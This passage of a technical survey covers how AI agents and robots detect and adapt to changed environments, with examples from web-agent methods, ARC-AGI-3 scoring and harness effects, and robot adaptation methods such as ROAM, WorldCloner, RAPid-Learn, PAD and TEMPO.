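Chen and colleagues emphasise that rules raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 2% to 23% on tasks that involve several sites. But there were only 48 of these tasks, and GPT-4o mini solved 12% of them without rules, so GPT-4.1's 2% may have been an unusually poor starting point. The reported overall gain, from 30% to 35%, is also doubtful. Weighting the rates in the table by the number of tasks gives 33.8% without rules and 34.6% with them, a gain of less than one point. The same calculation closely reproduces the reported totals for the other models.

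The rules made GPT-4.1 worse on the three largest groups of tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that on simple sites, where buttons work as expected, the rules add little information and the longer context hurts performance. Exploration uses about 7 million tokens per website, or about 39,000 per task if the agent then performs 180 tasks there. It also requires a safe environment, because an agent that clicks buttons on a live shop to find out what they do might place an order.

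### Learning a small adjustment vector

The second method, syntactic alignment, handles unfamiliar wording and formats. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent learns a vector δ, a list of 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues used. A language model ends by computing a list of numbers h, its last internal representation, and comparing it with a list w for each token in its vocabulary. The higher the result, called a logit, the more likely the model is to output that token. The method adds δ to h:

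logit(token) = (h + δ) · w = h · w + δ · w

At each step, the agent makes one small change to δ that reduces the model's average surprisal on its current input, which includes the instructions and what the agent has observed. If "Go" keeps appearing on the page, its logit rises. Suppose "Search" starts with a logit of 2.0 and "Go" with 1.0, so between these two the model chooses "Search" 73% of the time. If δ lowers the logit for "Search" by 0.5 and raises the logit for "Go" by 1.0, the model chooses "Go" 62% of the time.

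In the formula, δ · w doesn't depend on h, so δ adds the same amount to a token's logit wherever the agent might use that token. It can make the agent use the site's own labels, but it can't represent that "Go" opens a calendar on one page and a list of flights on another.

These success rates are for the open model Qwen2.5-14B. Chen and colleagues used only the vector on Tau-Bench, which tests agents that serve simulated customers, because that benchmark has no fixed environment rules to extract.

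| Benchmark | Neither method | Vector | Exploration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 17.0% | 18.0% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| BFCLv3 | 18.5% | 20.0% | 22.0% | 21.0% |
| Tau-Bench, airline | 21.6% | 25.2% | – | – |
| Tau-Bench, retail | 43.3% | 44.9% | – | – |

The vector adds only about 3% to the response time and needs no exploration, but its gains are small. One percentage point on WebArena is about eight tasks, and success on GitLab fell from 20% to 16%. The agent resets δ to zero at the start of each episode, so nothing it learned on one task can help or harm its performance on the next.

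Neither method checks whether the environment is unfamiliar. The agent explores every new site and updates δ at every step. Chen and colleagues propose a controller that would choose between the methods based on the environment's complexity. Failed predictions might help it choose, though they didn't test this. If the first ten clicks do what the agent expected, exploration is probably not worth 7 million tokens.

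An agent can also learn from its own attempts. In Reflexion (2023, cited in *Actions Should EARN Their Credit*, 2026), a language-model agent writes down why it thinks an attempt failed and is given those notes when it tries again. The agent needs some sign that the attempt failed, and a wrong explanation can mislead it on every later attempt.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

ARC-AGI-3, released by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, tests this kind of adaptation with turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Each turn, the player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. The launch prompt contained an instruction to win the game, but no explanation of how.

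There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 private ones for a competition. The Foundation designed the private games to be harder than the public ones and to share few of their mechanics. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, and doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set.

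The score measures how few actions an agent needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes it in a actions, the level score is

S = (min(1.15, h/a))²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. To save money, the Foundation stops an agent after five times the human median number of actions, where the score would be about 4%. The cap of 1.15 gives some credit for beating humans. The paper describes it as a maximum level score of 115%, although squaring 1.15 gives 132%.

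Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1/15 and level 5 a weight of 5/15. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and an agent completes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, so its game score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 = 11.25%

A game score can't exceed the combined weight of the completed levels, which here is 6/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all games. It depends on both whether the agent works out the rules and how efficiently it acts on them, so a low score doesn't show which of the two went wrong.

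### From 0.50% to nearly 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.37% against a baseline set by the second-best of ten human players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By April the ARC Prize Foundation had changed the baseline to roughly the median of the players who completed a level, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the revised table with 0.50%. Across 55 games of five levels each, that score is equivalent to completing about four opening levels at human pace and nothing else.

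These are later results on the semi-private games.

| Model | Date, 2026 | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March, rescored in April | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The harness is the software that runs the model, passes it each frame and controls what it can still see from earlier turns. Even scores on the standard harness aren't strictly comparable over time. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation changed the prompt that spring or summer to explicitly invite models to carry information forward, and didn't retest the six models it had already tested. But the prompt change is unlikely to account for most of a rise from 0.50% to 62.7%.

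ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives some idea of how Astra adapts. The model kept notes in a compact shorthand it invented, such as an ordered list of which coloured parts to extend or shorten and by how much. On the Provider Adapter harness, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. Once a leading model works out the rules, it usually acts about as efficiently as a person. The ARC Prize Foundation had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they solved a game.

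In ARC Prize's published ARC-AGI-3 results as of 20 November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. The list omits the harness used, but its figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, is close to Astra's Provider Adapter result, so comparing the new scores with 62.7% would be misleading. Some other models scored far lower. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles come with worked examples, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to find the rules by acting.

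### Why the harness matters

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July led OpenAI to examine the standard harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to reinterpret the game each turn from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a frame is 4,096 characters, so the history could hold at most about 42 frames.

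OpenAI changed the setup to keep the model's private reasoning and to summarise old context (compaction) instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. Both runs used the same weights, so the lower score partly reflected how much the model was allowed to remember.

The Provider Adapter gives Astra the same two features. Here are some of its scores at different reasoning effort settings.

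| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its best score on the standard harness by 34 points. For these games, keeping what it had already worked out mattered more than reasoning longer. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the models ran on different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

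Both harnesses are reasonable to use. The standard one compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter tests a model more as its developer intends people to use it. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, a co-founder of the Foundation, considers general-purpose settings fair if they are available to every API user and weren't created for ARC-AGI-3. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) is stricter and counts a game as a different environment if its description changes or its images are left out. By that definition, comparisons between agents have to keep both the description and the images fixed.

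A harness can also contain knowledge of the games. The Foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses with access to only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. The strategies transferred to only some games. With one harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

Notes can have the same effect. Agno, which makes software for agents, gave Gemini 3.7 Flash notes that GPT-5.6 had written about the public games, and Gemini's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42. Notes are an easy way to pass on what one model has learned, but an agent that starts with notes on a game no longer has to discover its rules.

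### Does the agent know that the rules are new?

ARC-AGI-3 can't be used to measure how well agents detect unfamiliar tasks, because every game is supposed to be new. An agent could get a perfect score by recognising exactly which rules were unfamiliar, or by assuming it knew nothing and exploring each game from scratch. Without familiar games in the test, there is no way to count false alarms or compute an AUC. The private games may also be more familiar to a model than their designers intended, since a developer could train it on thousands of generated games of the same type.

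A test of detection would start with games the agent has already mastered. In half of the runs, the researchers would change one rule at a random time without telling the agent. For example, a key might move a block two cells instead of one. After each move, the agent would report how likely it is that the rules have changed. Comparing its reports in these runs with those in matched runs without the change would give the false alarm rate, the AUC and the detection delay.

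Astra may already produce a signal that could help detect a changed rule. In a harness that let it write and run code, it built a program for one maze game that compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize didn't measure how reliably such checks would detect a changed rule. They should work unusually well in these games because the games are deterministic, so a single wrong prediction proves that the agent's model of the rules is incomplete. A wrong prediction is much weaker evidence on a website that changes from day to day, or on a damp ramp where the robot stops at either of two distances.

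## Learning during deployment when fixed weights are not enough

Task inference can only select among responses that training has already produced. Suppose the warehouse installs swing doors that open only if the robot pushes on them for two seconds. During training, every contact with an object lowered the robot's reward, so its policy never pushes anything. The robot may recognize from its memory that the doors are new, but no possible history would make the policy output a steady push.

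Sometimes the agent lacks a concept as well as a skill. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) tested an agent that makes a pogo stick in a grid world modelled on Minecraft. In one test a rubber tree appears, and the agent can get rubber only by standing one block away, placing a tap next to the tree and extracting the rubber. The agent's planner has no term for "one block away", so it can't express the correct plan.

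Developers can check whether inference is the problem by giving the agent a correct description of the change. If the agent still fails, as the oracle in Gran Turismo sometimes did with unusual cars, better inference won't help. Developers then have four options, listed from the smallest change to the largest.

| Option | What changes | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Select a stored behaviour | which policy is in control | the robot switches to a crawling routine on ice |
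| Repair a rule or world model and replan | the agent's description of the world | the robot records that a door no longer opens and takes another route |
| Update part of the network | for example, the layers that process images | the robot adjusts to a greasy lens |
| Retrain | the whole policy | the robot learns to push through swing doors |

### Choosing among stored behaviours

Chen, Chada and colleagues (2023), in *Adapt On-the-Go*, introduced Robust Autonomous Modulation (ROAM), which switches between behaviours within a single episode.

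1. Developers train several behaviours, each with its own policy and value function V, and keep a record of the states that each one visited.
2. Before deployment, they train the value functions further. For a state s from the record of behaviour j, the loss is

   (1 − β) × Bellman error − β log [exp Vⱼ(s) / Σₖ exp Vₖ(s)]

The Bellman error measures how far a value is from the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The other term raises the value of the behaviour that visited s and lowers the values of the others. At each step of deployment, the robot picks behaviour i with a probability proportional to exp Vᵢ(s). It can also train the chosen behaviour on its new experience, but this training requires a reward.

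Suppose the warehouse robot is sliding, and the value functions give 12 for normal driving and 10 for crawling. The robot would drive normally 88% of the time. But only the crawling routine's training included slides, so the estimate for normal driving is a guess. If step 2 lowers that estimate to 8, the robot crawls 88% of the time instead.

In simulation, a four-legged robot had to walk 10 metres while its feet became slippery or its joints froze in ways its behaviours had not covered. These are the average numbers of steps it needed, with a limit of 10,000.

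| Method | Slippery feet | Frozen joints |
|---|---|---|
| Train a single policy further | 8,089 | 3,797 |
| ROAM, selection only | 1,268 | 1,565 |
| ROAM, selection and further training | 1,018 | 1,199 |

Selection accounts for most of the improvement. Further training improves the results by another 250 steps in one setting and 366 in the other, but the reported spreads are 225 to 439 steps, so this extra gain may be due to chance.

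A real robot that could choose among five behaviours (normal walking and one limp for each leg) pulled heavy luggage to a finish line in 25.7 seconds on average, compared with 45.3 seconds using only normal walking. It often chose the limp for the leg attached to the luggage, which made it pull with the other three. With roller skates on its front feet, the robot finished in 27.3 seconds on average, but it never reached the line using only normal walking. Each average comes from only three trials.

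ROAM's choice of behaviour depends on β. On slippery feet, the robot took an average of 772 steps with β = 0.5 but 7,610 with β = 0.01. Developers have to choose β before they know what will change. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that some situations may be too far from every stored behaviour. If the robot has never learned to push, it can't open the swing door by switching between the behaviours it has.

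Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, select policies by their actual returns instead of value estimates. They train a family of walking policies with different levels of caution, then treat the choice among them as a multi-armed bandit problem, favouring those with higher returns. On unfamiliar terrain, their method identified the best policy within two minutes. Actual returns are more reliable than value estimates in unfamiliar states, but the robot has to complete an episode with a bad policy to find out that it is bad.

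### Repairing a model of the world

An agent that plans with explicit rules may need to correct only one of them. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes WorldCloner, which combines such rules with a neural policy.

1. During training, the agent learns rules that each consist of a range of states, an action and its effect. For example, "forward" might move the agent one cell from any position between 1 and 5.
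2. During deployment, learning is off, and the agent compares each rule's prediction with what happens. It raises an alarm if the same rule fails twice in a row, or if the same state repeatedly leads to wrong predictions.
3. After an alarm, the agent repairs its rules. If a wall now blocks position 4, it splits the old rule into positions 1 to 3 and position 5, and adds a rule that "forward" has no effect at 4.
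4. It then trains the policy on a mixture of 60% real experience and 40% experience that the repaired rules generate. With a larger share of generated experience, the policy didn't fully recover.

The researchers compared WorldCloner with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, which continued training, and with DreamerV2, the neural world model that Zollicoffer and colleagues turned into a detector. The table shows how many real steps each agent needed to recover in small grid worlds, averaged over three runs.

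| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Lava becomes safe | 139,000 | never adapted | 83,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

DreamerV2 needed fewer real steps than WorldCloner on two of the three changes, although Balloch and colleagues describe WorldCloner as more efficient than leading methods. WorldCloner has a clearer advantage in computation. After the key change, it made 1.6 million policy updates, while DreamerV2 made 382 million.

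WorldCloner can repair a rule after a single observation, but its policy needed nearly a million steps to relearn the door task. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would need about 27 hours to take that many steps. Training the neural policy is the slow part, so a planner that used the repaired rules directly might recover much sooner in a world this simple.

RAPid-Learn keeps the planner and uses reinforcement learning only for the step that fails. When extracting rubber no longer works, for example, the agent starts learning at that point in its plan. It earns 1,000 points for reaching a state from which the rest of the plan can continue, loses 350 if it makes the goal unreachable, and loses 1 for any other action. It stores the resulting skill for the next time that step fails.

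With the rubber tree, the best version of RAPid-Learn learned in about 28,500 steps and succeeded 95% of the time. Two methods that retrained an existing policy never learned the task. When the agent needed both a new way to break trees and a way to put out a fire, RAPid-Learn took about 4,000 steps, compared with 176,000 for the faster retraining method. A version of RAPid-Learn with ordinary random exploration also adapted far sooner than both retraining methods, so most of the advantage probably came from learning one part of the task instead of the whole task.

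The environment helped the agent by supplying the names of new objects and any new actions. RAPid-Learn also handles only changes that make a step of the plan fail. *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (Lorang, Lu and Scheutz, 2025) goes further by letting the agent discover new planning rules while it explores. If the agent can't reach a table because a door is shut, it stops assuming that it can always reach the table, and later learns that the door must be open. In simulated robot-arm tasks with several changes in a row, this method adapted faster than earlier combinations of planning and learning.

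### What NovGrid measures

WorldCloner's tests used *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a set of grid worlds. Researchers choose the episode in which a rule changes, and the agent has to notice the change by acting. The 11 ready-made changes fall into three types. A barrier makes the best solution longer, for instance by requiring two keys instead of one. A shortcut makes the solution shorter, and a delta keeps its length the same but requires different actions.

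NovGrid has four measures of recovery: how far performance stays above that of a random agent just after the change, how well the agent does after one more episode, how long it takes to recover, and its final performance. In a demonstration with a changed key, PPO took about 300,000 steps to settle at a reward of about 0.8.

Researchers could test detection in the same worlds, since they know exactly when the change occurs, but Balloch and colleagues left measures of detection to future work. The WorldCloner study doesn't report detection delays or false alarm rates either. Researchers could measure both by adding the matched clean runs described earlier.

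Detection and recovery need separate measures because an agent can keep performing well without detecting a change. A detector based on prediction errors can't detect a change that the agent never encounters. When lava became safe and opened a shortcut, DreamerV2 kept avoiding the lava, so its world model never made a wrong prediction and its performance never dropped. WorldCloner and PPO took more than 25,000 steps to react.

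### Updating part of the network without a reward

*Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir et al., 2020) proposed PAD, a method that continues training a policy after the reward is no longer available. The network has an encoder that processes images, an action head that chooses actions, and an extra head that solves a task whose answers are available without human labeling. For robot control, this task is to work out which action the robot took between two images.

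1. During training, the encoder learns from both the reward and the extra task.
2. During deployment, the robot acts, and the extra head estimates the action from the images before and after it.
3. The robot already knows the correct answer, so it computes the error and makes one small update to the encoder and the extra head.
4. The action head, which doesn't change, uses the updated encoder to choose the next action.

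Suppose the warehouse robot turns 10 degrees, but the extra head estimates 4 because there is grease on the camera lens. The squared error is 36, and the update changes the encoder so that the estimate for similar greasy images is closer to 10. The action head then receives features more like those it was trained on.

Here are success rates for a robot arm that pushes a cube to a target, with and without updates to the same trained network. The two real tests had 25 runs each and the simulated ones had 50.

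| Test | No updates | PAD |
|---|---|---|
| Real arm, patterned cloth with high friction | 64% | 88% |
| Real arm, moving disco lights | 72% | 84% |
| Simulated arm, moved mounting position | 86% | 84% |
| Simulated arm, several physical changes at once | 48% | 76% |

PAD's effect depends heavily on the choice of extra task. In a maze with new lighting, PAD raised the average return from −84 to 312 when the extra task was to predict how an image had been rotated, but lowered it from 239 to −460 when the task was to identify the action. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the extra task must depend on features that the main task also needs. If a developer chose the wrong one, the robot would get worse at its main task while its training error on the extra task fell.

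TEMPO, a recent successor from Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, updates the policy of a walking robot instead. TEMPO freezes the critic from the original training and adjusts the policy towards actions with a higher

Q(o, a) + λH

where o is the observation, H is the entropy of the critic's predicted returns and λ sets its weight. The second term discourages the policy from exploiting estimates that are confident but wrong. However, it also favours actions whose results the critic is less sure about, which is the opposite of caution.

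TEMPO focuses on difficult observations by scoring each at roughly 1/Q and keeping those with the highest scores. This works only if Q is positive. An observation with Q = −5 scores −0.2, so TEMPO would rank it as easier than one with Q = 5, which scores 0.2.

The paper reports improvements of up to 80% in its abstract and up to 50% in its introduction. The method also helped a real four-legged robot with a weight on one leg. But the policies had trained only on flat ground without varied conditions, which left more room for improvement than usual. The main risk is the frozen critic, which learned the value of actions under the old dynamics and might still rate late braking highly on ice.

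PAD and TEMPO both adjust a skill the agent already has. To learn to push through a swing door, the robot would probably need full retraining, ideally in a simulator that includes the door. Retraining takes the longest, and developers have to test the whole policy again.

### When learning is worth the cost

Suppose the robot's old policy earns 2 points per step in the changed warehouse. If it learns a new one, it loses 1 point per step for 300 steps and then earns 8 per step. With N steps left, the two choices earn

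keep the old policy: 2N

adapt: −300 + 8(N − 300) = 8N − 2,700

Adapting earns more if 8N − 2,700 > 2N, so more than 450 steps must remain. In general, if learning takes T steps, the break-even point is

N = T × (r_new − r_learning) / (r_new − r_old)

where each r is the reward per step. A method that learns in 100 steps lowers the break-even point to 150. If learning works only half the time and otherwise leaves the robot earning 2, the average afterwards is 5 and the break-even point rises to 600. A single crash during learning that costs 600 points raises the original figure from 450 to 550.

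### Learning without a reward

In the warehouse, the robot may not receive a reward that measures how well it is doing. Some of the methods above, including WorldCloner, need the actual reward. Others use a substitute, such as PAD's extra task, TEMPO's critic or the remaining plan in RAPid-Learn. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts vision-language-action models with a reward for estimated progress at every step, so the policy can improve before the episode ends. It uses no value function because a single episode provides too little data to learn one.

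An agent cannot identify a new goal from any of these substitutes alone. If fragile parcels now go to a new counter, a critic trained on the old goal will still give a higher score to driving to the old counter.

### Exploring without causing harm

An agent that needs a new skill has to try actions whose results it doesn't know. In RAPid-Learn, the agent loses 350 points when it reaches a dead end, so the penalty can discourage dead ends only after the agent has reached one. The environment then resets for a new episode. In a warehouse, an agent that crushes a parcel while learning can't undo the damage by starting a new episode.

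The robot can do most of its risky practice in a simulator or repaired world model, and limit its speed when it practises in the real world. It could also restrict itself to behaviours that have already proved safe, as ROAM's selection does, though a limp that is safe on one floor may be dangerous on another. If the robot's first real push against a swing door could injure someone on the other side, a human should supervise that push.

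These limits also make beneficial changes harder to find. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) compared exploration algorithms in a grid world where lava became safe. Only some of them discovered the shorter route. But if the lava might still be deadly, testing it would risk destroying the robot to save a few steps. Developers can reasonably let the robot miss such shortcuts until someone has checked them.

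### Forgetting the old conditions

Training on new experience can overwrite what a network learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. After training on 300 icy stops, the robot might brake 4 metres before every corner, including dry ones where 1 metre is enough. If its inputs don't distinguish the two floors, a single policy without memory can't brake correctly on both.

RAPid-Learn avoids overwriting the old skill by storing the new one beside it. It tries the original step first and uses the new skill only when that step fails, so it returns to its old behaviour if the change disappears. Trying the old step first is harmless when a tap produces no rubber, but on ice the failed attempt might cause a collision. The robot would then need to choose the right skill beforehand, perhaps from its location.

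If developers update a shared network, they can include old experience in each round of training or penalise departures from the original policy, as SeRO does. They should also keep a copy of the old weights. NovGrid doesn't measure forgetting, because after the change it evaluates the agent only in the new world. A simple addition would be to restore the original rules at the end and count the steps the agent needs to regain its old performance.

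### When the alarm is wrong

Updating an agent when its environment has not changed may do no harm. PAD updates at every step without waiting to detect a change, and its performance in the original training environment stayed virtually the same. In episodes ten times the normal length, it still improved results on six of seven tasks with altered colours.

Relearning a whole task loses more reward. In the break-even example, a false alarm makes the robot earn −1 instead of 2 per step for 300 steps, a loss of 900. With 1,000 steps left, adapting after a correct alarm gains 3,300, so adapting is worthwhile if at least 21% of alarms are correct. With only 500 steps left, the gain falls to 300, and at least 75% of alarms must be correct.

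WorldCloner's rule of two failures in a row suits grid worlds where actions always have the same effect. If a door latch sticks on 5% of attempts, two failures in a row occur about once every 420 attempts even though nothing has changed. WorldCloner can represent several possible effects of an action, but the researchers didn't test it in a world where effects vary randomly. A cautious developer would train a copy of the policy after an alarm and replace the old policy only if the copy does better in tests.

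### Recalibrating the detector

After the robot learns to brake on ice, its old detector will keep raising alarms there. In the earlier PEDM example, a dry stop scored 0.01 and an icy one 0.25. If the dynamics model still predicts dry-floor motion, every successful icy stop looks abnormal, and operators may miss an alarm about a failing brake among the false ones. The new policy can also cause alarms on dry floors, because braking 4 metres before a corner produces states that were rare under the old policy.

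Raising the threshold above 0.25 would stop the alarms on ice, but the detector would miss a brake fault that scores 0.20 on a dry floor. Developers should instead retrain the dynamics model on both floors, so that it predicts stops on ice correctly, and then set a new threshold from separate clean episodes.

Even this can hide a danger if the model's inputs don't show which floor the robot is on, because the model then learns that any stop may be short or long. As on the damp ramp, PEDM gives both results low scores, so a long stop caused by a worn brake on a dry floor looks like a normal stop on ice. Giving the detector the robot's location, or using separate models for the cold store and the main floor, would let it tell the two cases apart.

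WorldCloner uses the same rules to predict the world and detect changes, so it recalibrates automatically when the rules are updated. This prevents repeated alarms, but the rules describe only what usually happens, not whether it is safe. If the brake fails twice, the updated rule may predict that braking has no effect, in which case the next failure matches the prediction and raises no alarm.

Frequent recalibration can also conceal a slow decline. Suppose wear increases the robot's stopping distance by 1% a day, and the detector allows a 10% increase. With a fixed reference, the alarm sounds on day 10. If the detector resets its reference every week, the stopping distance increases by only about 7.2% between resets, so the alarm never sounds, even though the distance doubles in ten weeks.

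Developers can prevent this by keeping fixed safety limits outside the learning system. The novelty detector may learn that a 2-metre stopping distance is normal in the cold store, but a separate check should still stop the robot if an obstacle is within its stopping distance.

They also need to decide which experience may count as familiar. Before adding icy episodes to the detector's clean data, they should confirm that the adapted policy stops with enough distance to spare, because a robot that didn't collide may have been lucky. They should then repeat the old detection tests, including those for worn brakes and a jammed wheel, with the new model and threshold. Until the detector passes, the robot should drive slowly or stay out of the cold store.
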